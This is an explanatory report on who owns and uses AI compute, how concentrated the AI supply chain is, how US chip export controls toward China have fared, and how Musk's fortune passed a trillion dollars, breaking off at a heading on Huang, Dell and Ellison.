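Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned an estimated 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The similarity to the American share of 72% is a coincidence, because these five companies have data centres abroad and other companies own chips in the United States. Epoch AI estimates ownership from the sales of five chip designers, dividing the chips among buyers using company accounts, capital spending and analysts' estimates. Google has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total and several times as many as all Chinese companies together.

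The companies that develop frontier models use much less than this. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025, counting research, training and the running of finished models:

| Developer | H100-equivalents used | 90% confidence interval | Share of 16 million in operation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
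| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |

The last column uses 16 million instead of 20 million because chips take time to install. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) assumes a three-month delay between sale and use, which gives 16 million. The five developers would then be using 38% of the compute in operation. With a six-month delay, 12 million would be running, and the developers' share would be about half.

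Some of these estimates are firmer than others. OpenAI has published the electrical capacity of its data centres, which rose from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. The figure for Anthropic relies partly on a memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. It is hard to tell how much of their own compute Google and Meta use for frontier AI. About half of Google's goes to its cloud business, and Meta uses a great deal of its compute to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

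Frontier developers' share of compute could grow fast. If OpenAI and Anthropic together had 20% of the world's compute and quadrupled it every year while the world total tripled, they would have more than 80% after five years. OpenAI's compute grew that fast in 2024 and 2025, but spending on AI chips and data centres is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and the two companies cannot outgrow the whole industry for long without using nearly all of its compute.

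OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so if either built Amodei's "country of geniuses", it would run mostly on rented chips. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 from a competitor. The competitor could refuse to renew the contract, and Anthropic would then have to find other chips while they are scarce. But a company with half-empty data centres needs customers, and Anthropic also rents from Amazon and Google, which limits what any one supplier can demand.

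### Revenue and use

AI revenue is more concentrated than compute. OpenAI and Anthropic were earning a combined $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 and $105 billion by August, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026). The Decoder's *AI startup revenue hits $80 billion* reports that the two companies receive 89% of the revenue of 34 leading AI startups. OpenAI has to give Microsoft 20% of its revenue until 2030, and Anthropic shares some of its revenue with Amazon and Google. Together, OpenAI and Anthropic spend over $30 billion a year more than they earn.

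China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. The comparison is rough because some of the Chinese companies' AI income comes indirectly, through cloud services and advertising, and is hard to separate from the rest of their business. The gap is still large given how much people use their models. The economist Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, found that Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity in July 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, while American developers' models accounted for 33%.

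OpenRouter's data probably overstate the popularity of Chinese models, because the service suits people who want to compare models and switch to a cheaper one, while large customers can buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But both figures may be accurate, because they may measure different things. Users of open-weight models don't have to pay the developer, so China could have great influence over which AI the world uses while American companies collect most of the money.

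### An index of concentration

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, which is the sum of the squares of all the participants' percentage shares. Three companies, for example, make all the world's high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor inside an AI chip. The largest has about 57% of the market, and the published index implies that the others have about 22% and 21%:

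57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174

Akimitsu calculated or collected the index for each stage of the AI supply chain, as of July 2026. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and American authorities consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same score, which is 2.4 for memory.

| Stage | Largest participants | Index | Equivalent number of equal participants |
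|---|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | One company with 19% | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud computing | Three companies with 63% | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| High-bandwidth memory | One company with 57% | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC with 90% | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | ASML with 100% | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Gallium production | China with 99% | about 9,800 | 1.0 |

Advanced packaging joins the processor and its memory into a working AI chip. Leading-edge lithography uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest circuits. Chipmakers also need small amounts of gallium, a metal.

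Akimitsu concludes that public debate has focused on AI developers, the most competitive part of the chain, and has neglected the suppliers they cannot do without. The ownership of AI chips supports the low concentration score for cloud computing. If Google owns 25% of the chips, the other four hyperscalers share 46% and many small owners hold the rest, the concentration index is between about 1,150 and 1,700.

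The index for models is much less reliable because it comes from OpenRouter, where users can easily switch models. Measured by revenue, two companies hold 89% of the market among startups, which would give an index of at least 3,960 even if they were the same size. That is too high for the whole industry because it leaves out Google, but the industry's revenue index could easily be above 1,800.

The table also switches from companies to countries at gallium. The index for gallium would be about 9,800 even if several Chinese companies competed to produce the metal. Counting models by country raises their index too, to about 4,000, because Chinese organisations released 48% of the frontier models in Akimitsu's 2025 sample and American ones 41%. Akimitsu reports an index of about 5,539 for 2026, but it is based on only 23 models. Concentration does increase from models to raw materials, but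 by less than the table suggests.

### Chokepoints

Several of the tightest bottlenecks in the supply chain are outside the United States and China. TSMC does most of the world's advanced packaging, and Taiwan makes 92% of the most advanced processors. ASML is Dutch. Two of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory, SK Hynix and Samsung, are South Korean, and a shortage of this memory limits Huawei's output of AI chips. Besides gallium, China processes 93% of the world's graphite and 90% of its rare earths, which go into the batteries, magnets and power equipment that data centres need. Electricity is a bottleneck in the United States, where a new power plant typically waits about five years to connect to the grid.

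Controlling a chokepoint mostly gives the power to stop others. ASML could prevent a country from building new factories for the best chips, but it could not train a frontier model with its own machines. A cutoff also wouldn't stop chips that are already running. It would still put a country behind quickly, because the compute sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If total compute grew at the same rate, a country that had 10% of it and could buy no new chips for a year would end the year with 4%.

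Suppliers cannot always use this power to become rich. If gallium made up 0.1% of the cost of an AI chip, a tenfold rise in its price would make the chip only 0.9% more expensive. Akimitsu therefore thinks the danger is losing the supply. China has already restricted it, requiring export licences for gallium from 2023 and banning exports to the United States in 2024.

China's controls on gallium become less of a threat once other countries have time to respond. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Western refineries process about a third of the world's aluminium ore but recover almost none of its gallium. Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped producing gallium because China's was cheaper. Since China introduced its controls, companies have announced new gallium projects in six countries. ASML would be far harder to replace because no other company has its expertise.

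A high index does not prove a company can charge what it likes. Akimitsu acknowledges that a dominant supplier may have little power over prices if new competitors can enter easily or if its customers are powerful. ASML has no rival for its most advanced machines, but it sells them to a few giant chipmakers and would lose heavily if one stopped buying.

This evidence weakens but does not refute the claim that a few AI developers hold the power. The developers depend on chip factories they do not control, and OpenAI and Anthropic also rent nearly all their compute. But a government that wanted to use AI for surveillance or war would get much more from a frontier model than from an ASML machine, and the companies that make those models still decide who can use them and how.

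### The position of other countries

According to the customs figures, countries other than the United States and China account for 18% of the compute added since 2022. Companies from those countries may own less than that. American hyperscalers own 71% and China owns 5%, and the remaining 24% includes the shares of other American companies, such as SpaceXAI and the cloud provider CoreWeave.

Countries with little compute can still matter as suppliers. Asia supplied 65% of the world's exports of AI-related goods in 2025, with 18% coming from China and 12% from Taiwan, according to Insurance Business' *US AI imports surge, report finds*. Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion* reports that Mexico provides about a quarter of America's AI-related imports. These figures cover many goods besides chips, including cooling and electrical equipment. They also count the full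 value of each shipment, so a country that assembles servers from expensive imported chips looks more important than it is.

*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) distinguishes between what a country's companies do and what happens on its territory. Swiss companies hold nine of the supply-chain positions it identifies, but only one of those activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam has four activities on its territory and only one belonging to a Vietnamese company. Its government can tax and regulate a foreign chip-assembly plant, but it cannot stop the owner from building the next one elsewhere. Liu and Turobov also compared countries' positions with 117 policy documents and found that governments tend to write about language models and investment, and to overlook the materials, packaging and networking equipment that may be their real source of influence.

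The countries with the strongest positions are mostly American allies. *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (Goujon, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) judges that a group it calls the G7+ dominates chips and cloud computing, while China dominates raw materials and connected devices and is level with the group in AI models. The United States would look much weaker in chips without its partners. Taiwan is the most exposed of them, because a war or blockade there would cut off the factories that nearly everyone relies on. China would also have a lot to lose, since Epoch AI estimates that it is 2.7 times as exposed to chip supply disruptions as the United States.

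Other countries have resources that they have not turned into influence. Brazil has about a quarter of the world's reserves of both graphite and rare earths but produces almost none of either. The Democratic Republic of the Congo mines 73% of the world's cobalt, but China, which has barely 1% of the reserves, refines 79% of it. Brazil and Congo could build refineries, but a new plant needs years of investment, and established Chinese competitors could cut their prices until it closed.

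## What export controls show about keeping a lead over China

Davidson did not know whether a leading country could stop others from copying its technology. The closest thing to a test began in October 2022, when the United States imposed export controls, which limit sales abroad, on advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It wanted to slow China's progress in AI, especially for military use, and to keep American companies ahead.

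### The rules and their reversals

The first rules covered chips above a certain performance limit, so Nvidia designed chips for China that fell just below it. About a million Nvidia chips reached China legally in 2024, and Epoch AI reports that most were these versions. Washington has changed the rules so often since then that Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* compares them to the American tax code.

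| Date | Change in American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The Biden administration restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. |
| October 2023 | It extends the rules to more chips, and to Chinese companies' operations abroad. |
| December 2024 | It restricts sales of high-bandwidth memory. |
| January 2025 | It announces a worldwide licence requirement. The Trump administration drops this in May, days before it would have taken effect. |
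| April 2025 | The Trump administration requires licences for the H20, a chip Nvidia made to satisfy the earlier rules. It relents in July. |
| November 2025 | The White House blocks the B30A, a reduced version of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. |
| December 2025 | Trump allows sales of the more powerful H200, with 25% of the money going to the US government. |
| November 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts the renting of chips abroad to Chinese companies. |

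The H20 and the H200 are now the only AI chips that Nvidia may sell to China, according to Teleamazonas' *Nvidia endurece controles de exportación para evitar el desvío de chips* (2026). Reuters' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025) cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that the H200 is almost six times as powerful as the H20. Blackwell chips, the best that American companies were using at the time, trained models only about 1.5 times as fast as the H200.

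Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies. If all were H200s and arrived, they would provide about as much compute as Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce in 2026. But many may never have arrived. Deccan Chronicle's *US Allows Nvidia To Send Advanced AI Chips To China With Restrictions* (2026) relays a report that Chinese officials would approve H200 purchases only in special circumstances, such as university research.

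### The chips that China makes

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also several times less powerful, so its output would come to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. The Council on Foreign Relations also arrived at 4%, generously assuming that Huawei would make two million chips.

Controls on what Huawei needs to make chips explain much of this. Without the most advanced lithography machines, its Chinese manufacturer fits only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC does. Memory is an even tighter limit for now. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the December 2024 rule took effect, but Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips will have Chinese-made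 high-bandwidth memory, and half of the total will use a slower kind of memory.

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese high-bandwidth memory alone, its output in 2028 could be about 1% of Nvidia's. Huawei's output would grow slightly from this year's level, to about a million H100-equivalents, while Nvidia's would roughly quadruple to nearly 100 million. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much memory as Chinese factories could supply, it would reach only 11% of Nvidia's output. In an optimistic scenario for 2030, Epoch AI projects that Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

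Huawei's software is another weakness. When the Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Huawei's chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. But *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* reports that another Chinese developer, Zhipu AI, trained its large GLM-5 model entirely on Huawei chips. China's main problem is therefore that it has too few chips, at least for training models of that size.

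### Smuggled and rented chips

The United States has had less success keeping finished chips out of China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The median estimate is 660,000, about a third of China's AI compute. At the upper end of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of it.

Epoch AI estimated the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways. It first added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say have gone missing or been diverted, nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure because some allegations may be false and some chips may not have reached China, then scaled it up on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China's grey market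 by the number of chips each might sell, and gave about 700,000.

Both estimates are based on little evidence. Nobody knows what fraction of chip smuggling the authorities detect, so Epoch AI drew on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged diversions. In the larger one, prosecutors allege that employees of the server maker Supermicro diverted $2.5 billion of equipment, although the indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of it to China. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that seems to have tens of thousands fewer chips in its data centres than it imported. American authorities have investigated it for more than two years.

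The $3.2 billion gap between Chinese and Malaysian records of server shipments is also consistent with smuggling, according to Epoch AI. That sum would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at the prices in the Supermicro case. The true number could be much lower, because some of the servers may have been ordinary and smuggled chips can cost up to twice the normal price.

Those high prices are also good evidence that the controls work to some extent. Chinese companies would not pay double for a smuggled Nvidia chip if they could easily buy enough good chips legally.

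Renting was simpler than smuggling, and until November it was legal. Chinese companies used chips in data centres abroad, mostly in Southeast Asia. Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI* cites Institute for Progress estimates for 2026 that attribute 24% of China's AI compute to remote access and 22% to smuggling. By these estimates, almost half of the compute available to Chinese companies came through channels that the controls had failed to close. The 22% is not far from Epoch AI's figure of one third, which covers only chips inside China. If rented chips are included in the total, that third becomes about a quarter.

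Under the new rule, foreign data centres need an American licence to rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* (2026) puts the threshold at roughly 750 H100s. Existing operators have 90 days to get a licence or drop their Chinese customers. The Institute for Progress had expected rented chips to provide about half of the growth in China's compute in 2027, and one of its experts thinks the rule could halve that contribution. If so, China would lose about a quarter of the compute growth expected that year.

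The effect of export controls depends heavily on enforcement. In 2025 the United States had eight export-control officers worldwide, one of them in Southeast Asia, and it plans to have 20 by the end of 2026. When an officer visited a warehouse in December 2025 to check on Nvidia servers, the company showed the officer dummies with stickers peeled from the real machines, which prosecutors say had gone to China. People in the industry told the Wall Street Journal that some small companies with only Chinese customers may find it more profitable to smuggle chips into China than to look for new customers.

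Nvidia's chief executive, Huang, said for years that there was no evidence of smuggling, but told a Senate committee on 3 December that he believed it was happening. Nvidia now requires foreign companies that specialise in renting out AI chips to use software that can verify where the chips are. The software already monitors more than 100,000 processors, about 2% of the number Nvidia will sell this year.

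### How far behind Chinese models are

Chinese companies publish many of their best models with open weights, so tests of open-weight models give a fair idea of what China can do. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long these models take to match scores that closed models have reached. On 3 December 2026, the best Chinese open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind closed models, while Amazon's new open-weight model, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

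Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models had been four months behind on average since January, based on its own index of capabilities. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen, so the private tests probably better show how it handles unfamiliar work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts China as a whole about six or seven months behind.

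Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, campaigns for open models and has compared the length of the tasks that open and closed models can complete. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports that Mozilla found open models 4.4 months behind in September. Mozilla also calculated that open models were doubling the length of their tasks every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5 months. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about 11 months. That is unlikely if they are catching up mainly by copying, because copying gets harder as the gap closes.

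Some of China's best models are closed. In mid-November Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, but it kept the weights private, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals* (2026). Tests of open-weight models may therefore slightly understate what Chinese companies can do.

### How a sevenfold gap in chips becomes a gap of months

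The United States has about seven times as much AI compute as China, yet its models are only months ahead, partly because each step up in capability takes several times as much compute as the last. When training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, as it did in early 2025, a sevenfold advantage gives a lead of about 16 months. The combined gain from more compute and better methods was about 40-fold a year, so if Chinese developers had the same methods as soon as American ones did, the advantage in chips would give a lead of only about six months.

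New figures from Anthropic suggest that training methods matter a great deal. On 4 December its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published measurements of how well successive models predicted text after pretraining, the first stage of training. According to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (2026), three versions of Claude Sonnet were almost identical on this measure but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 also predicted text about equally well but scored 127 and 149. Kaplan attributes such gains to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks such as coding and learns from the results.

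Kaplan also disclosed that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations each. An H100 working at a fifth of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 operations a second, so 30,000 of them could perform 10^26 operations in a little over three months. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to almost a hundred times as much computing power as those 30,000 chips provide. China therefore has enough chips to train models of this size, if its developers know how.

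Besides the final training run, developers need compute for the experiments that lead to better methods and for serving customers. Sam McCandlish, another of Anthropic's founders, said that compute is still an important foundation for AI research, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. The disclosure also covers only most of the company's models, and a reader replying to backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, pointed out that the most capable ones may have used more.

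Chinese developers can skip many of those experiments because American companies have already done them. The best-known shortcut is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the output of a better one. Chinese companies can also adopt techniques that have already worked elsewhere, buy the same training material more cheaply once it exists, and learn from published research, gossip and espionage. ChinaTalk estimates that without this help China would be 13 or 14 months behind, about twice its actual lag.

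Developers who are behind can copy the leader only while they have access to its methods and models. If an American company automated its research and kept the resulting models to itself, Chinese developers would have much less to copy and would depend more on their own chips. The small gap between today's models is therefore weak evidence that China could keep up during the kind of recursion that Hendrycks and his co-authors describe.

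A gap measured in months also leaves out how many copies of a model each country can run. If China had a model as good as the best American one but only a seventh of the chips, it could run roughly a seventh as many AI workers in its laboratories, companies and armed forces. Export controls may do more to limit the number of AI workers China can run than to delay its development of such a model.

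### Open-weight models as a route around borders

Chinese technology also reaches the United States through open-weight models. @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に* (2026) cites an estimate that Chinese models processed 4.5% of companies' text on OpenRouter in early 2025 and 63% in July 2026. UA.News' *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (2026) reports that Chinese developers' models processed 73% of all text on the service in the week to 3 December, while American developers' models processed 19%.

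These figures do not measure how many American companies use Chinese models, since OpenRouter has customers in many countries. Some do use them. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company relied heavily on Alibaba's Qwen because it was fast and cheap. But Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* found several organisations that could not use Chinese models because of compliance rules or worries about their image. Outside OpenRouter, American products are far more popular, with 81% of app downloads in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News.

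A government cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it, so open weights do more to spread AI than smuggled chips do. In July 2026 the White House hinted that it might ban American companies from using Chinese models. Within about a week, 235 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, had signed a letter against restricting open models.

But a downloaded model is little use without chips to run it. Moonshot's Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. The best open model that fits on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader in Mozilla's comparison, a much bigger gap than the four-month lag suggests. Most users will have to rent access to the largest open models from someone with a data centre, often an American hyperscaler.

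The supply of free models could also shrink. Moonshot tightened its licence terms for Kimi K3, Alibaba restricts commercial use of the largest version of Qwen 3.8-Max, and Meta has moved from open models to a closed one. Companies publish weights when doing so helps their business, and they may stop once they have enough customers.

### The dispute over whether controls help

Amodei wants democracies to have as large a lead as possible, to give them "breathing room" to slow down and make AI safer. He thinks China will overtake a country that slows down by more than its lead. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. A government that always wants to be further ahead will never use its lead to slow down. ChinaTalk adds that slowing down would shrink the lead less than Amodei assumes,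 because Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from.

Huang and his allies argue that the controls hand the Chinese market to Huawei. Some American officials accepted part of this argument and hoped that selling the H200 while withholding newer chips would slow China's push for chip independence, according to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*. Both sides have money at stake. Nvidia wants access to a market that Huang has valued at $50 billion a year, and Anthropic competes with the Chinese developers that would use the chips.

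Chinese chipmakers have gained customers. Tom's Hardware reports a forecast that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market will fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years. But China is short of chips, so its chipmakers can hold a large share of the market without supplying many chips. As long as memory limits how many chips Huawei can make, extra customers cannot increase its output much, so Huang's argument is weak in the short run.

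This argument is more convincing over a decade. Developers who cannot get Nvidia's chips use Huawei's instead and find faults in its software, which helps Huawei fix them. Epoch AI thinks this could eventually make Huawei's chips much more competitive. Analysts also expect China's largest memory maker to increase its high-bandwidth memory capacity twentyfold between the end of 2025 and 2028.

The Chinese government has acted as if it agrees with Huang that American chips would hold back Chinese ones. It told companies to avoid Nvidia's products, and restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again. When Trump approved the H200, Chinese officials considered making companies buy domestic chips as well. The Decoder's *U.S. blocks Nvidia's downsized AI chip* reports that officials at the industry ministry think local chips can already replace Nvidia's for running finished models,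 though perhaps not for training new ones. Much of this comes from unnamed sources, and Beijing has said little in public. If the reports are right, the United States could not stop China's drive for self-reliance just by selling it more chips.

### The missing comparison

Both sides of the dispute over export controls rely on guesses, because nobody can observe how China would have developed with free access to American technology after 2022. With ASML's best machines and foreign memory, Huawei might now be a serious rival to Nvidia. Or Chinese companies might have bought nearly all their AI chips from Nvidia and left Huawei with few customers. Chinese models might have caught up with American ones, or they might still be behind because American companies had more money to spend.

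Policy changed often, but comparing the periods before and after each change doesn't isolate the effect of the controls, because other things changed at the same time. While the H20 was restricted, from April to July 2025, smugglers sold more than $1 billion of AI chips in China, according to the Financial Times. But the most popular were Blackwell chips, which are much better than the H20 and which smugglers might have sold anyway. When Washington allowed the H200, Beijing discouraged companies from buying it, so researchers could learn little from the decision about what China would do with an unrestricted supply.

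It is too early to judge the rule on rented chips. *Chip-Exportkontrollen* cites a report that several Chinese developers are extending the time between new models from six months to a year or more, and attributes this to the rule. The rule was only about two weeks old at the time, so the developers must have been preparing for a shortage or already facing one.

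## The record of personal fortunes up to the first trillionaire

iDNES.cz (2026) reports that Americans received 94% of the net gains among the 500 people on the Bloomberg Billionaires Index, a daily ranking of the world's richest people, in the first nine months of 2026. On 10 September, the index's top ten were all American for the first time since it began in 2012.

### How the rich lists value a fortune

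Bloomberg and Forbes publish the two best-known rankings of personal fortunes. Shares in public companies are easy to value, since the lists only have to multiply the number of shares by the market price. Bloomberg uses the price at the end of each trading day, according to IBTimes Australia's *10 Richest Men In The World* (2026). Forbes also publishes estimates during the day.

Private companies have no daily share price, so the lists base their estimates on what investors last paid for shares, either in a funding round or in a tender offer, when investors or the company itself buy shares from existing owners. Estimates can therefore stay the same for months and then jump. On 10 December 2025, Bloomberg put Elon Musk's fortune at $460.6 billion, including $136 billion for his stake in the rocket company SpaceX. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Would Almost Be Instant Trillionaire From Giant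 SpaceX IPO* (2025) calculated that his fortune would reach $952 billion if SpaceX went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, even if nothing else changed. Later that month a tender offer valued SpaceX at $800 billion, twice its August valuation. Forbes then added $168 billion to its estimate of Musk's fortune, bringing it to $677 billion, according to Wealth Professional's *Elon Musk rewrites the rich list*.

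Executives often hold unvested shares, which they can keep only if they meet conditions such as staying in their jobs. Wealth rankings usually leave these shares out, according to MarketWatch's *Elon Musk is now richer than any American ever* (2026). Musk's 1.3 billion restricted SpaceX shares, for example, would have been worth $195 billion at the price on the first day of trading.

Musk's Tesla options show how much these rules affect estimates of his fortune. In December 2025 Forbes counted options from a 2018 award at half their value, because a judge had cancelled the award. Musk exercised them in 2026, but he can keep the resulting shares only if he remains a senior Tesla executive until January 2028. Herald Business reports that Forbes therefore removed about $116 billion from its estimate in June, which left him with $962 billion. If Forbes had counted those shares in full, he would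 still have been a trillionaire.

### Musk's first trillion dollars

In February 2026 SpaceX merged with xAI, Musk's AI company, in a deal that valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion (Bloomberg Government's *Musk's SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026)). The combined company sold shares to the public at $135 each, and they opened at $150 on 12 June. Bloomberg's estimate of Musk's fortune rose to almost $1.05 trillion, more than three times that of Google co-founder Larry Page, the second-richest person (South China Morning Post's *Elon Musk becomes world's first trillionaire after SpaceX IPO* (2026)).

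| Date in 2026 | Bloomberg's estimate | Forbes' estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June, first day of trading | $1.05 trillion | $1.1 trillion |
| 16 June, peak | $1.32 trillion | $1.45 trillion |
| 24 June | $957 billion | $962 billion |
| Late July to early August | $684 billion | $696 billion |
| 5 October | $1.04 trillion | |
| 25 November | $813 billion | $817 billion |
| 3 December | $902 billion | $905 billion |

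The two estimates differ most at the peak, probably in part because SpaceX's shares briefly traded much higher during the day than at the close.

Musk's first spell as a trillionaire lasted 12 days. *Elon Musk was the world's first trillionaire for 12 days* (Roytburg, 2026) attributes the fall in his wealth to fears of higher interest rates and to news that SpaceX planned to borrow $20 billion to $25 billion. By late July, SpaceX shares had lost half their peak value, and Musk had described himself online as a "(Former) Trillionaire" (Fortune, 2026). Bloomberg's estimate of his fortune reached its low of $683.6 billion at the start of August. *Elon Musk is a trillionaire again* (Burleigh, 2026) reports that the estimate passed $1 trillion again in October. It fell again in November.

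On 3 December Musk had $902 billion by Bloomberg's estimate, $43 billion more than Jeff Bezos, Larry Page and Sergey Brin combined. TASS's *Musk's wealth is $43 bln above combined fortune of world's next three* (2026) reports that his fortune had nearly doubled in a year. This overstates the year's growth, because Bloomberg's estimate in early December 2025 did not yet reflect SpaceX's rising price. Forbes's latest estimate, reported by Inc. Russia (2026), is only about a third higher than the $677 billion it published later in December 2025.

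### The comparison with Rockefeller

John D. Rockefeller, who founded the oil company Standard Oil, had about $900 million at his peak in 1913. After adjusting for inflation, that is only about $30 billion today, which would not put him near the top of the list. But the American economy was also far smaller then, so economists usually compare historic fortunes with a year's gross domestic product (GDP). MarketWatch did this for Rockefeller and for Musk's fortune in early October 2026:

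Rockefeller: $900 million / $39.5 billion = 2.3%

Musk: $1.02 trillion / $32.56 trillion = 3.1%

The steelmaker Andrew Carnegie reached 1.1% when he sold his company in 1901. In October, Musk was the richest American in history by this measure. But he needs about $742 billion to match Rockefeller, and he had less than that in August. His ratio was about 4.1% at the June peak, 2.1% at the August low and 2.8% on 3 December.

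These percentages measure a fortune's purchasing power relative to the size of the economy. If Rockefeller could have sold everything at its estimated value, he could have bought about eight days of American output, and Musk in October could have bought about eleven. Musk's 3.1% does not mean he owned that share of the American economy, because GDP is what a country produces in a year, while a fortune is what somebody owns at one moment. American households together own well over $150 trillion, more than four times a year's GDP, and Musk's fortune in December was at most 0.6% of that.

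The ratio also rises when investors pay more for the same profits, which makes fortunes from different periods hard to compare. It is also a poor measure of control. Rockefeller's wealth peaked two years after the Supreme Court broke up his monopoly, Standard Oil.

### How much of Musk's fortune comes from AI

In early October Musk had about $157 billion in Tesla shares, $13 billion in the Boring Company, which digs tunnels, and $3 billion in Neuralink, which makes brain implants. Nearly all the rest, about 83% of his fortune, was SpaceX. The investor Tunguz (2026) broke down SpaceX's business in 2025 as follows:

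| Business | Revenue | Operating profit as a share of revenue | Capital spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starlink (satellite internet) | $11.4 billion | 39% | $4.2 billion |
| Rockets | $4.1 billion | −16% | $3.8 billion |
| AI, including the social network X | $3.2 billion | −199% | $12.7 billion |

SpaceX's AI business brought in only 17% of the company's revenue, and some of that came from advertising on X. The business lost $6.4 billion and took most of the money that SpaceX invested. Morningstar's *6 Charts on SpaceX's Pre-IPO Financials* (2026) describes Starlink as effectively subsidising xAI.

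Investors value a company for the profits they expect, so AI's share of SpaceX's value could be much larger than its share of revenue. The February merger put it at 20%. Four days before trading began, analysts at the investment research company Morningstar estimated about a quarter. Owens, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors*, valued the AI business by averaging three scenarios, which depended mostly on whether SpaceX could run data centres in orbit:

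| Scenario | Probability | Value per SpaceX share |
|---|---|---|
| Orbital data centres fail | 43% | $41 |
| They work but stay a small part of the industry | 50% | $70 |
| They provide a fifth of AI computing capacity outside Russia and China by 2040 | 7% | $154 |

The average was about $63 a share, less than half the offer price of $135. Rockets and Starlink accounted for about $40, cash net of debt for $6, and AI for the rest. If the values for rockets, Starlink and cash are right, people who bought at the offer price paid about $89 a share, or two-thirds of the price, for AI and more distant projects such as a city on Mars.

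AI's share of Musk's whole fortune in October was therefore between about 17%, using the merger's figure, and about 55%, using the offer price and Morningstar's value for everything else. Neither figure includes the part of Tesla's share price that reflects hopes for self-driving cars and robots. Separating AI from the rest of the fortune is also somewhat artificial, because orbital data centres would need SpaceX's cheap rockets. The first trillion-dollar fortune is at best a partial example of AI making someone rich, because most of SpaceX's revenue still comes from satellite internet and the value of the AI part depends mostly on future success.

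### Huang, Dell and Ellison

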